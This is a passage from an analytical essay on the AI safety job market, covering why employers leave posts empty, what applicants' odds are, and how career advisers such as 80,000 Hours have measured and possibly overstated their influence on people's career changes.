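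The interviews don't show how common these difficulties are. Most of the professionals came through outreach that followed the first article, so people who had struggled had more reason to take part. The authors didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. Both authors had been trying to enter the field and hoped to build a service to fix the problem. The employers' figures, such as the 670 applications, are less vulnerable to this bias because an organisation has little reason to invent them.

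Other accounts from the same year are similar. In a June comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Karen Maria Alston described watching talented professionals spend months on courses, networking and volunteering just to reach the starting line.

### Acceptance rates and the number of trainees

Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, 2,000 to 2,500 people may complete the research fellowships in 2026. Both figures are estimates from April 2026, and the acceptance rate comes partly from unpublished research.

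*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gives a low estimate of roughly 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. Fellowships may train more than that in a single year, though some people complete several and are counted each time. The field would still have to grow very quickly to employ most of them.

MATS reports that 80% of people who took part in its programme before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Other programmes shouldn't promise the same rate, because MATS is one of the most prestigious fellowships and its earlier participants probably faced less competition for jobs than this year's will.

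A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* described organisations receiving 300 to 500 applications for each position. A fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants takes about one in 33, much better odds than one in 500, because it has many places to fill. These better odds are little help to an experienced manager, because most fellowships choose people for their research skills.

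Some fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, even when thousands apply. Their organisers apparently believe that too few applicants are good enough.

### Why employers leave posts empty

An employer should be willing to keep a high bar and wait if the best candidate will achieve several times as much as the next. Suppose the ideal candidate would do three units of useful work a year and a good runner-up would do two, but finding the ideal candidate takes another eight months. After two years, either choice would have produced four units, so waiting is better only if the work goes on for longer than that. An organisation that expects to have only one year to make a difference should hire the runner-up, who would do two units in that year, compared with one from the ideal candidate.

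A commenter on *Struggling to Transition into an EA-Aligned Job* linked the large number of applicants to the same belief in heavy-tailed talent. Employers who want the very best person encourage many people to apply and then reject nearly all of them. The commenter still thought it reasonable to favour applicants with a record of successful work in the movement. An employer can trust such a record more than an interview, but favouring it makes it hard for anyone to get a first job there.

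The high bar also makes sense only if employers can recognise the best person. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. When employers can't rank candidates reliably, they lose less than they think by hiring a good one early.

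MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what they needed. Because experienced researchers who can manage and mentor are scarce, organisations choose juniors who need little supervision, which excludes many who would do well with a mentor. The shortage of senior people also slows spending. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants, and some have said they pass over promising projects because they lack time to examine them. A group waiting for such a grant can't hire, even though the donor has the money.

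Vetting applicants takes more work now that AI tools let people tailor a CV so closely to a job advert that employers learn little from it. One recruiter phoned applicants and found that some couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. Employers respond with more tests and interviews, or rely on people they know. In the first round of research interviews by Linnik and his co-author, personal connections were the most common way to fill roles in operations and management.

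An interviewee in the second round suggested copying the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of basic abilities such as writing and analysis. Those who passed could work for any federal agency and had two paid years to see whether the job suited them. AI safety organisations are separate employers, so they would have to agree on a test and trust the results. They could start with a shared test for one type of job, such as operations.

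*Fear of a bad hire.* A poor manager can do a lot of damage in a team of ten. 80,000 Hours says it would rather miss a hiring target than take on someone mediocre. It ran two hiring rounds for its internal systems team, in late 2019 and early 2020, without hiring anyone. It later decided it had been wrong to look for people who had managed offices or worked as personal assistants. When it looked instead for unusually capable people who shared its mission, it made a hire in September 2020. The post had stayed empty at least partly because of the employer's own requirements rather than a lack of good applicants.

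Employers looking for a head of operations want both professional experience and an understanding of AI safety, but most candidates they meet are either committed juniors or experienced people who are new to the subject. Training programmes mainly produce researchers. Some adverts make the mismatch worse by combining several jobs into one, or by using titles that a specialist from another industry wouldn't search for.

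Low pay may contribute to the shortages, and an ordinary business that couldn't find staff would consider raising it. In 2017, 80,000 Hours talked in detail with five people about joining full-time, and four were worried about its salaries until they heard about a recent rise. It thought low pay might have lost it good candidates in earlier years. Pay has probably mattered less for technical researchers, but nonprofits may still struggle to attract senior managers from companies.

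These explanations overlap, but they imply different career advice. If the bar is high, most rejected applicants should look elsewhere, whereas if managers are scarce, some of them should learn to manage. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| High bar | Runners-up who get similar jobs elsewhere do much worse than the people who beat them |
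| Few managers | Employers hire more people from the same pool after gaining a manager |
| Costly vetting | Shared tests fill posts faster without more bad hires |
| Fear of a bad hire | Employers take more unfamiliar people when they can offer a paid trial or fixed-term contract |
| Mismatch of skills | Senior posts stay open while junior posts have several good finalists |
| Low pay | Good candidates turn down offers, and more accept after a rise |

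The interviews support several of these explanations but don't show which matters most. Employers could collect better evidence with little effort by recording, after every hiring round, whether they would have hired the runner-up if they had been able to pay for a second post. If they would have, that would suggest a shortage of money or posts. If they wouldn't have because nobody could manage the new hire, that would suggest a shortage of managers. If most said that the runner-up wasn't good enough, there would be better evidence for the old message about a lack of talent. 80,000 Hours already surveys employers about its job board and could add the question.

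### What one vacancy costs

Screening the 670 applications for the special projects role at five minutes each would take one person about 56 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. Assuming each applicant spent two hours on the form, they would together spend 1,340 hours applying for one job, 24 times as long as the employer would spend screening them.

Applicants may be using AI tools to fill in many of those forms with very little effort. In a similar calculation, Linnik and his co-author found that if only a tenth of the 670 applicants took the task seriously, they would still spend 134 hours on it. If the 20 strongest applicants then each did eight hours of work tests, that would add 160 hours, plus about 20 for the employer to mark the tests at an hour each.

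An employer can save itself time by reading CVs faster. One interviewee mentioned spending 30 seconds on each. At that pace, 670 CVs would take less than six hours. But an unfamiliar background takes longer to understand, so quick screening favours people whose fellowships and employers the reader already knows.

Leaving a full-time job empty for eight months also loses about 1,400 hours of work, slightly more than all 670 applicants together spent on the form. A careful process that takes two extra months therefore has to produce a noticeably better hire to justify the delay.

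*On failing to get EA jobs*, written by someone who had applied unsuccessfully to many programmes, suggests starting with a short form and asking for more at each stage. If all 670 applicants spent ten minutes on the first form and only the best 10% went on to spend two hours, the total time spent applying would fall from 1,340 hours to about 246. The employer would lose some information at the first stage, and a shorter form might attract even more weak applications. It would probably still be worth it, because few employers can properly read two hours' work from 670 people.

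Employers could also make the process more useful to rejected applicants. Seven interviewees wanted better feedback because they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had lost to someone better. One organisation has tried sending general feedback to everyone rejected at the same stage, which takes much less time than writing to each person.

### What to tell an applicant about the odds

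An adviser who says "the field needs people like you" should also tell the applicant how many people usually apply for the job she wants. A strong applicant's odds are better than one in 670, because many of the others have no realistic chance. If she is regularly among the 20 best applicants, and each of them is about equally likely to get the job, her chance is about one in 20 per application. The table shows her chance of having no offer after several applications, assuming their outcomes are independent.

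| Chance of an offer per application | No offer after 7 | No offer after 20 | No offer after 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 12% | 1% |
| 5% | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 93% | 82% | 67% |

Someone who is always in the top 20 therefore has about a one-in-three chance of ending up where the 2019 applicant did, with 20 applications and no offers. She can learn little about herself from seven rejections. If she began by thinking each row equally likely, the chance that she belongs in the bottom row rises from 33% to 44% after seven rejections and to 63% after 20. Real applications aren't fully independent, because employers talk to each other and may share the same doubts, so a long run of rejections can be somewhat stronger or weaker evidence than this.

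An applicant can learn more from how far she gets each time than from the number of rejections. A pharmacist who applies for ten biosecurity jobs and never passes the first screening should assume something is wrong. Even with a one-in-five chance of passing each time, she would fail all ten only about 11% of the time. She may be applying at the wrong level, or describing her work with medicines in terms the employer doesn't recognise. If she reaches three final interviews in ten attempts, she is probably employable and should keep going, perhaps after some interview practice.

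Before she starts, the adviser can help her set a limit. Chapman spent nearly four hours on each application, so 15 at that rate would take about 60 hours. She could spread them over six months while keeping her job, and agree to review the plan after the tenth, or sooner if she is using up savings she needs. Seven of the professionals interviewed in 2026 reached a point where carrying on no longer seemed sustainable, and setting a date in advance makes it easier to stop before that.

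The pharmacist should spend some of the time talking to people instead of filling in forms, because so many operations and management jobs go to people the employer already knows. A small piece of paid work would give an employer better evidence than another cover letter. Five of the 18 professionals began building their own projects after months of applications, though one warned that this could leave the field with many small, disconnected efforts. An independent project also needs a client or a funder, and she shouldn't treat founding one as the natural next step after failing to get a job.

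When she reaches her limit, the adviser should be willing to tell her that stopping is sensible. She could stay in pharmacy, take a public health job with some responsibility for biosecurity, or work on a different problem where her skills are in demand. Trying again makes sense when something relevant has changed, such as her experience, the jobs on offer or her savings. If nothing has, an adviser who only encourages her to keep applying is asking her to spend more time and money on a shortage she may not be able to help fill.

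## Measuring whether the advice changed careers

Suppose a pharmacist hears a podcast episode about engineered pandemics in 2021, speaks to an adviser in 2023 and joins a biosecurity group in 2025. To honestly count her as a success, the adviser has to know whether she would have joined the group without that conversation, and she may not know that herself.

The delay between advice and career changes makes the effect of the advice harder to measure. 80,000 Hours estimates that people change their plans one to four years after the year in which they mainly used its services. Its count of plan changes for any year therefore mostly reflects earlier work, and staff can spend several years' budgets on a service before they learn whether it worked.

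Most of the evidence also comes from self-reports. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* credits the organisation with changing people's plans, and about a quarter of the first 107 people it counts knew the staff personally. Such people may exaggerate out of goodwill, or forget how much friends and other groups influenced them. 80,000 Hours thought it had more likely overstated its influence on them than understated it.

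Credit for a career change is hard to divide when more than one group helped. In the notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours gives the hypothetical example of Sally, who changes career after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. If she needed both, each group can truthfully claim that she wouldn't have changed without it, so both count her. If either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim this, so neither counts her. 80,000 Hours knew this was unsatisfactory but had found no better method. Advisers in a small field often help the same people, so adding their totals together would probably overstate what they achieved.

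Most of the value also comes from a few career changes. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded more than 2,000 career changes and attributed about 70% of its impact to the 21 it rated highest. Misjudging three of those would affect its impact estimate more than misjudging several hundred of the others.

### Counting changes of plan

80,000 Hours called its first measure the *significant plan change*. It counted people who had become at least 20 percentage points more or less confident in a career path, cause or next step, credited 80,000 Hours with the change, and had a plausible story about how it happened. Its example is a student who thinks she has a 55% chance of going to medical school and a 45% chance of going to law school. She reads an article on the site and moves to 75% and 25%, which is just enough to qualify.

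By December 2013 80,000 Hours staff had collected 107 cases and dated 14 of them to 2011, 34 to 2012 and 59 to 2013. These dates are partly guesswork, so the growth may be less steady than it looks. Staff used what they knew of the person in 60% of cases. In another 25% they assumed that the change came six months after the person discovered 80,000 Hours, and they spread the remaining 15% across the years in proportion to the others. They also wrote up ten cases chosen at random and asked each person to correct the account, which can catch factual errors but not a person's mistaken belief about what they would otherwise have done.

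Many of the changes were still intentions. Of the 107 people, 39 were earning to give. They expected to donate more than £2.5 million over the next three years and attributed £700,000 of it to 80,000 Hours. So far they had given £200,000 and attributed £70,000 of that to 80,000 Hours.

The definition lasted until 2015. 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* gives three reasons for dropping it. Nobody could reliably measure a shift of 20 percentage points. The definition also included people who had only gone from 80% to 100% sure of their existing plan, and it confused what caused a change with what people credited for it.

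Under the new definition, 80,000 Hours counted a plan change when someone said the organisation had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. A mathematician who moved into economics counted, as did someone who kept the same job but began giving away another 10% of their income. Someone who decided that AI was the most important problem but changed neither job nor donations didn't count.

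The new definition was easier to apply, but it made the monthly count depend on people's own opinions. The count alone didn't show whether the changes would have happened anyway or whether they were improvements, and 80,000 Hours planned to examine those questions separately every year or two.

80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* counts 453 such changes by the end of 2015, 353 of them new that year. The same table gives 100 up to the end of 2014, fewer than the 107 that 80,000 Hours had already reported for the end of 2013. The organisation says its older figures shrink because it moves people to a later year when they make a further, more valuable change, and removes cases that new information disproves. It is unclear whether this accounts for the whole difference.

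### Weighting each change by its impact

A simple count of plan changes gives a new donor the same weight as the founder of a research institute. In October 2015, 80,000 Hours therefore began to score each change at 0.1, 1 or 10 according to how much extra good it expected to result. The total became known as *impact-adjusted significant plan changes*. In 2015 the number of new changes grew by 377% while the weighted figure grew by 120%, so most of the extra changes must have been small.

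80,000 Hours later added scores of 100 and 1,000 and stopped tracking changes worth 0.1. The table shows typical cases and the numbers that 80,000 Hours had recorded by the end of 2018. Someone whose score rose over time can appear in more than one row.

| Score | Typical case | Recorded, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to give away a tenth of one's income | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school in order to work on AI safety | 133 |
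| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at a leading organisation | 20 |
| 1,000 | As for 100, but about ten times as valuable | 1 |

One example from 2018 shows how much judgement a score required. Caleb W. was a policy adviser in the New Zealand government who had already decided to work on existential risk when he applied for advice. He then took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University in Washington, and thought there was less than a 50% chance that he would have done so without 80,000 Hours. Otherwise he would probably have taken a less prestigious degree at home or stayed in his job, with the same goal. To score the case, someone had to estimate how much more valuable the Georgetown degree was than those alternatives.

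The yearly totals varied for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. They fell from 2,211 points in 2017 to 1,713 in 2018, although the number of career changes scored at 100 rose from two to ten. More than 40% of the 2017 total came from one person with a score of 1,000. 80,000 Hours removed several prominent appeals to fill in its survey, and responses fell from 6,680 to 3,909, which reduced the count of small changes. Staff had also unintentionally become stricter about what deserved a score of 10, and thought they had undercounted that group by about 20%.

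The measure was also a poor guide for planning. For 2017, 80,000 Hours aimed to triple its points while concentrating on changes worth 10 or more. It abandoned the target halfway through the year because those changes take one to three years to appear and the projects it had planned were better suited to producing small changes.

In a discussion of 80,000 Hours' 2016 appeal to donors, a forum user called Michael raised a deeper objection. The organisation claimed credit both when someone left earning to give for direct work and when someone else did the opposite. Both changes could be improvements only if each person moved to what they did best, which nobody had shown. 80,000 Hours replied that most people were leaving ordinary careers, and that a switch between two good options would earn a low score or none. It added that evidence about filling talent gaps will always be weak, so donors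 who insist on strong evidence would never pay for such work. That argument is a reason to accept uncertainty, but it doesn't make any particular estimate more believable.

In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some said 80,000 Hours had played a much smaller role than it had claimed, and Cotra estimated that it had overstated its impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours applied a stricter standard, five changes that it had scored at 100 or more no longer qualified.

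80,000 Hours called this its most important mistake of that year. It had been too quick to believe that its advice could redirect a career, particularly for people who already knew others in effective altruism and would have had help from them. It had also miscounted cases where it only sped up a change. Someone who moves into AI safety two years early gains two years of work there but loses the skills she would have built in the meantime, and 80,000 Hours hadn't fully subtracted that loss. Many donors also hadn't found the scores useful.

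### The two measures that replaced it

In 2019, 80,000 Hours put about one person's full-time work into two new systems. Staff examine the most valuable cases, which they call *top plan changes*, in depth, asking what else influenced the person and what the person would otherwise have done. They measure the value of these cases in *discounted impact-adjusted peak years*. A peak year is a year of work by someone at their most productive. Staff adjust it for how valuable the job is and count later years for less than earlier ones.

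In a simplified example with invented numbers, an adviser causes a researcher to spend ten peak years in an AI policy job half as valuable as the standard one. If each year counts for 10% less than the year before, the ten years are worth about 6.5, and halving that gives 3.3 discounted impact-adjusted peak years.

Each step is a judgement on which two members of staff may differ, so the result is less precise than it looks. The analysis takes hundreds of hours and lags years behind events. It still depends largely on interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, whom interviewees may not want to disappoint.

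For the wider group, staff use *criteria-based plan changes*. They check whether a case meets fixed criteria instead of estimating its value. This is quicker and makes it easier for two people to reach the same answer. The system is meant for cases like a graduate who takes a government job on AI and says she might not have done so without 80,000 Hours. However, a high count could consist entirely of modest changes. 80,000 Hours wasn't sure how well this measure tracked the top changes, and thought both systems together still missed a substantial part of its impact.

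*80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) reported 188 criteria-based changes in the first year with figures for both measures. It also reported 11 more top changes than the year before, after staff had added 12 and removed one that no longer met the standard. Todd concluded that 80,000 Hours had produced fewer changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. He wasn't sure why, but his leading explanation was that its audience had grown very fast between 2015 and 2017 and had briefly included many people who were easy to help.

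Todd also lowered his estimate of changes per full-time member of staff by 20% for 2018 and 2019, and raised it for 2016 and 2017. If an organisation is still revising its estimate of a year's work three or four years later, its newest figures are weak evidence. 80,000 Hours no longer relies on any single measure, and instead combines case studies with surveys, usage data and opinions of its published work.

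### Hundreds of recorded changes and claims of thousands

By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had tracked a total of 604 plan changes, which it defined as major decisions to pursue a higher-impact path that people say they might not have made without the organisation's help. It had already recorded about 2,000 by 2018 under an older, looser definition, so the total depends heavily on what it chooses to count.

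80,000 Hours' *Our impact and credibility* states that "thousands of people have shifted their career plans" because of its advice. Under an older definition, which included pledges to donate, the recorded number comes close to "thousands" without any adjustment. Under the newer definition, 80,000 Hours estimates that the true number was about 2,000. This is 3.3 times the recorded number, because it expects to hear about only some of the changes it causes, so its records include only roughly three in ten of those people.

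Surveys surely miss some cases, since few readers fill them in. But people who credit the organisation are probably more likely to reply than people who used it and would have made the same move anyway, so the advice may have mattered less in the missing cases than in the known ones.

80,000 Hours has also claimed to have moved over 1,000 people towards work on AI. It doesn't divide the 604 or the 2,000 by cause, so readers can't check one claim against the other. The claims could be consistent if about half of the 2,000 chose AI, or if the larger claim includes people who switched after 2022. An older count, for 2015 and 2016, is much smaller and more exact. 80,000 Hours found 46 people who wanted to do AI safety research, worried about existential risk, had studied a relevant quantitative subject, and had moved in that direction because of the organisation. One reader reasonably asked how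 senior they were, since an undergraduate's plan to do a doctorate is a long way from a finished piece of research.

Donors can't settle these questions by reading the cases. When a forum user asked how cost-effective further spending would be, 80,000 Hours answered that it couldn't share much of its data because the data contains personal details or comes from other people's analyses. Privacy is a good reason not to publish names, but it doesn't prevent the organisation from letting an independent researcher read the files and report on them, as Cotra did for the top cases.

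### Surveys of what influenced people

In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 59% of respondents credited 80,000 Hours with helping to get them involved. According to 80,000 Hours, 34% named it when asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, placing it second after personal connections. The 2022 figures were similar, at 58% and 31%.

The 34% is the more useful figure for judging career advice, and it comes from a survey that 80,000 Hours doesn't run. But respondents could name several influences, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have achieved less without 80,000 Hours. The survey also misses readers who took an AI safety job without joining the movement, and readers who ignored the advice.

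In 2020, Coefficient Giving ran a more relevant survey of people working on or interested in problems that affect the long-term future. It weighted answers by its own estimate of how valuable each respondent's career was. This suits a field where a few people matter most, but it makes the results depend on the funder's priorities.

80,000 Hours reports that its ranking depended on the question. It tied for first when people wrote freely about what had increased their positive impact, came second when they rated items on a list, and came fourth when they chose their top four influences. The respondents overlapped with the AI safety field but weren't a sample of it, so their answers can't be used to estimate what share of AI safety workers 80,000 Hours influenced. A larger survey from 2023 is not public, but the funder told the organization that 80,000 Hours had helped the careers of a similar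 proportion of people between 2020 and 2022.

These surveys are better evidence than the organisation's own counts in that respondents compared the organisation with other influences instead of answering a question about it alone. But they are no better at showing what would have happened without it. Someone who names a podcast as a major influence might have found the same ideas in a book a month later.

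### How other advisers count

Probably Good sensibly reports its 85 or more moves into impactful careers separately from its 190 or more changes of plan, since plans can fall through. It also checks clients' estimates of what they would have done without its help. This catches inconsistent answers, such as crediting Probably Good with everything after reading one page, but not sincere mistakes, and the interviewer works for the organisation that wants the credit. The figure of 85 would be easier to interpret alongside the average probability that clients gave in those estimates.

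High Impact Professionals recently removed a small number of career transitions from its records because they hadn't happened in the end. Few readers would have noticed if it had left them in, so the correction is a reason to trust its remaining records a little more.

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work improving the lives of animals, has tried to combine placements and counterfactuals in one unit. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) defines an *importance- and counterfactuals-adjusted placement* as roughly the value of making a top candidate appear from nowhere and take an average job at an effective animal charity. Two people who each had an even chance of getting such a job anyway would together count as about one. The organisation credited its online course with five adjusted placements, based mostly on interviews for people placed from 2022 and on rougher estimates for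 2021. Other advisers report hundreds of people helped, but five adjusted placements may represent more real change than a much larger count of people who say that a course helped them.

### Randomised trials

People interviewed about the help they received can only imagine what would have happened without it. In a randomised trial, an organisation offers help to people chosen at random and compares them with those who weren't chosen. 80,000 Hours said in its analysis of the first 107 changes that it would consider such a trial of its coaching, but it doesn't appear to have run one. A decade later, the evidence it gave donors still consisted of tracked cases, placements and surveys.

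Animal Advocacy Careers ran separate randomised trials of one-hour advising calls, similar to those at 80,000 Hours, and of an online course of about nine weeks that ended with help in drawing up a career plan. It registered both studies in advance so that it couldn't choose which results to emphasise after seeing them. It found tentative signs that both services helped, but warned that problems with the method ruled out firm conclusions. The results may not carry over to AI safety advising, because the participants wanted to help animals and an AI safety adviser's clients face a different job market. But the trials show that a small organisation can randomise career advice.

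80,000 Hours could do the same without turning away anyone it now helps, since it already rejects most applicants. It could accept the strongest as usual and draw lots among those close to the bar. The size of the trial would depend on the size of the effect it wanted to detect. The table assumes equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The last column compares the number of people receiving calls with the 1,317 calls that advisers held in 2024.

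| Effect of a call | People needed in each group | Years of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moves into AI safety rise from 10% to 15% | about 680 | 0.5 |
| Moves into AI safety rise from 10% to 12% | about 3,800 | 2.9 |
| Very valuable changes rise from 0.6% to 1.2% | about 3,900 | 3 |

The last row uses a real rate. Of 764 people advised in 2014–2016, 2017 and the second half of 2018, 9 had gone on to make changes scored at 100 by the end of that year, or about 1.2%. A trial could therefore show fairly cheaply whether calls have a large effect on ordinary career moves. It would probably reveal little about the rare cases that supposedly supply most of the value, which would still need careful interviews.

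A trial would be harder now than in 2014 for two reasons. Rejected applicants can use the AI adviser or another service, so the trial would compare a call with other help rather than with no help. Two or three years later, staff would also have to contact the people who didn't get a call, many of whom would have no reason to reply. Offering a small payment for answering and checking public job profiles would help.

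### The analysis that cut paid marketing

Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships. The results generally met or beat its expectations, but in the second quarter of 2025 its staff looked at who was arriving and concluded that the advertising wasn't attracting particularly promising users as cheaply as they wanted. 80,000 Hours then cut this spending and put more effort into videos and other material that people find without advertising. It kept its book giveaway, which the analysis hadn't called into question.

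The results could have met expectations and still been disappointing on careers if the expectations were about audience size. The number of newsletter subscribers doubled from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024, while the hours people spent with 80,000 Hours' content rose by 30%. The typical new subscriber may have been less interested than the typical old one.

Earlier records show a similar pattern. In 2015, 42% of people who changed their plans named online content as the main trigger and 16% named coaching. But among 13 people whose changes scored 100 in 2017 and 2018, five named one-to-one advising, four named a conversation in the community, and two named online research. Advertising mostly brings people to articles and videos, which seem to produce many modest changes. The articles may also matter for larger changes, because people usually read for years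 before they speak to an adviser.

80,000 Hours published the conclusion but not the figures behind it, so outsiders can't tell how it defined a promising user or how far costs exceeded its limit. Still, the decision reflects well on its evaluation, because staff acted on a result that made a large past expense look worse.

The marketing cut also allows a rough test of whether advertising changes careers. 80,000 Hours attributes slower newsletter growth and fewer website visits in late 2025 mainly to the cut. If advertising had been changing careers, there should be noticeably fewer career changes over the following four years among people who first arrive after mid-2025. The test is imperfect because the focus on AI and the new video channel changed the audience at the same time.

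### What a career change costs

80,000 Hours' estimates of its cost per plan change fell quickly in its early years. Its estimate for the period to 2013 was £3,500, based on total costs that included £233,000 for donations staff could have made if they had taken well-paid jobs instead. By the end of 2015 the estimate was £1,088, counting only money spent. Its 2016 appeal to donors mentioned influencing a graduate's career for £500. Some of the fall reflects growth, but the organisation also left out staff members' lost earnings and counted smaller plan changes.

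A more recent calculation is possible for 2020, because both the cost ($3.15 million) and the number of criteria-based changes (188) are public. The table divides the cost by the number of changes, then repeats the calculation assuming that some of the changes would have happened anyway. The last column applies 80,000 Hours' estimate for its whole history, that the true number of changes is 3.3 times the recorded one, which would give about 620 changes for 2020.

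| Share of changes that needed 80,000 Hours | Cost per change, recorded cases only | Cost per change, with unrecorded cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $17,000 | $5,000 |
| 50% | $34,000 | $10,000 |
| 25% | $67,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $168,000 | $51,000 |

Cotra's check suggests starting from the 50% row. The true share could be higher, because she examined top cases under the old scoring system and 80,000 Hours has since tightened its standards. It could also be lower, because many people who make smaller changes have been in contact with several other groups.

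The table divides a year's spending by career changes that mostly began in earlier years, when spending was lower, so it probably overstates the cost per change a little. It also covers changes in every cause. If a third of the people had moved into AI safety, a donor who cares only about that cause would have to triple each figure.

80,000 Hours thinks an average plan change is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the world. At $200,000 per change, the service would cover its costs in every row. At $30,000, it would not cover them in three of the four rows that count only recorded cases. The value of a plan change matters as much as the counterfactual share and is harder to check, because the average depends on a few exceptional careers.

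Costs have risen since. The 2024 budget was $10.38 million, and it would have to produce about 620 recorded changes to match the 2020 cost per case. Most of those changes would appear between 2025 and 2028.

The same calculation can be applied to the advertising. Dividing $4.8 million by the 283,000 or so subscribers added in 2023 and 2024 gives about $17 each. This is approximate, since the money also covered half of 2025 and some subscribers came by other routes. For the advertising to match the top-left figure in the table, about one in 1,000 new subscribers would have to change careers because of 80,000 Hours.

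### What would make a claim of influence credible

An adviser can improve its evidence most easily by asking people about their plans before advising them. 80,000 Hours' application form already asks which careers someone is considering. If the pharmacist wrote in 2023 that she expected to stay in hospitals, and had never heard of the biosecurity group she later joined, her form is better evidence of the advice's effect than anything she remembers in 2025. If she had already listed the group as her first choice, the adviser should claim much less credit.

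Someone outside the organisation should conduct at least some of the interviews, since Cotra got different answers from the same people by asking in more detail. The interviewer should ask which other groups helped, and advisers who share a client could agree to split the credit for that person's career instead of each claiming all of it. The employer should also say how good the runner-up for the pharmacist's job was.

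These interviews needn't be expensive. An independent researcher could interview 30 people chosen at random from a year's recorded changes and estimate the share who really needed the adviser to within about 18 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the 10% row of the table from the 50% row. There are too few of the very top cases to sample, so the researcher should examine all of them.

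An adviser that won't assign calls at random can still compare applicants who just cleared its bar with those who just missed it. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so if the same share of each has moved into AI safety two years later, the calls probably made little difference to people near the bar. If a much larger share of the advised group has moved, the adviser can cite that gap as evidence that the calls worked, instead of relying on advisees' gratitude.

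## Who gets advice and who pays for it

Even if an adviser can prove that its calls change careers, it still has to justify whom it chooses to advise and show that its funding doesn't distort its advice. Most advisers in AI safety came out of the same movement, and several depend on the same grant-maker.

### Choosing people for their ability

80,000 Hours says in its May 2026 strategy that it targets people who are "unusually high in ability" and open to thinking about problems impartially, collaboratively and with attention to scale.

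Choosing applicants who seem most able can look like helping those who need it least. A graduate of a famous university with savings and well-connected friends will probably seem more able at 22 than an equally capable person who worked night shifts through college. Free, charity-funded advice then adds to her advantages. People turned down by a well-known adviser may also conclude that the field doesn't want them.

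80,000 Hours would reply that it exists to reduce risks to the world, not to make careers fairer. Its strategy is based on the assumptions that career impact is often heavy-tailed in the most important areas, and that the people who achieve most are more likely to show great potential when young. Most of its services cost almost nothing per extra user, so anyone can read the website or search the job board. It selects people mainly for calls and headhunting, favouring those whose impact it thinks it can increase most.

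There is good evidence that in some kinds of work a small minority achieves far more than the rest. In 2012 the management researchers Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis found this pattern in most of the groups they examined, which included more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. But they counted things like publications and awards, which don't measure how much good someone did. 80,000 Hours has also credited most of its impact to a few career changes. That is weaker evidence, because staff scored the changes in multiples of ten, so a few high scores could easily outweigh everything else.

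Selecting applicants because a few would do far more good than the rest makes sense only if an adviser can recognise those few in advance. Suppose 1,000 people apply for advice and the adviser has time for 140 calls. With advice, ten of the applicants would each do 100 units of good and the other 990 would each do one unit.

| How well the adviser selects | Exceptional people advised | Exceptional people turned away | Share of the possible good |
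|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 1.4 | 8.6 | 14% |
| Three times better than chance | 4.2 | 5.8 | 28% |
| Six times better than chance | 8.4 | 1.6 | 49% |

Even moderate skill doubles the good that the calls do, which is a strong argument for selecting applicants. But the adviser in the middle row still turns away most of the exceptional people, and each of those mistakes loses as much good as rejecting 100 ordinary applicants. Nobody outside 80,000 Hours can tell which row is closest to its record without following up the people it rejected.

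Some people missed out on advice without anyone assessing them. Around 2017, 80,000 Hours put a form on its website for people interested in becoming specialists on China. The form invited them to "speak to us", but responses went to a contractor, who didn't reply to people he chose not to advise. By mid-2020 the form had received about 200 responses, and at least one person wrongly believed that the main advising service had rejected them. Staff then found about five forms that nobody was checking carefully. 80,000 Hours thought the China form had probably kept some excellent people from applying for advice. It linked that form to its main application and removed the others.

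Selecting people by age may also lead to mistakes. 80,000 Hours' usual upper age limit of 45 would exclude Chapman, who began his career change at 57. Yet 80,000 Hours says in its strategy that older people can often contribute sooner, an advantage that matters more if AGI is close. Successif and High Impact Professionals fill part of this gap. In 2026 Coefficient Giving also sought to fund career services for mid-career and senior professionals, because existing ones mostly serve students.

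### People with similar backgrounds and views

In effective altruism's 2020 survey, 71% of respondents were men, 76% were white and 82% were 34 or younger. These figures are old and cover the movement rather than AI safety, but the two share many members.

80,000 Hours' own staff were even less varied for years. Its full-time core team was three white men in 2014, when it identified the problem, and seven white men at the end of 2017. In those years it started judging candidates by trial work instead of interviews, because it considered interviews more biased, and wrote more about careers that many women enter, such as nursing and psychology research. About half of its nine or so freelancers were women. For 2018, one of its top priorities was to hire at least one person from an under-represented group, and it was willing to use up to a tenth of its resources to do so. It reasoned that a narrow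 team attracts more people like itself and so misses talented people.

Similar opinions may do more harm than similar backgrounds. The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer argued in 2020 that effective altruists put too much weight on *value alignment*, meaning agreement with the movement's values, methods and priorities. She thought choosing people for their agreement would make the movement more uniform, more deferential to its leaders and less able to notice its mistakes.

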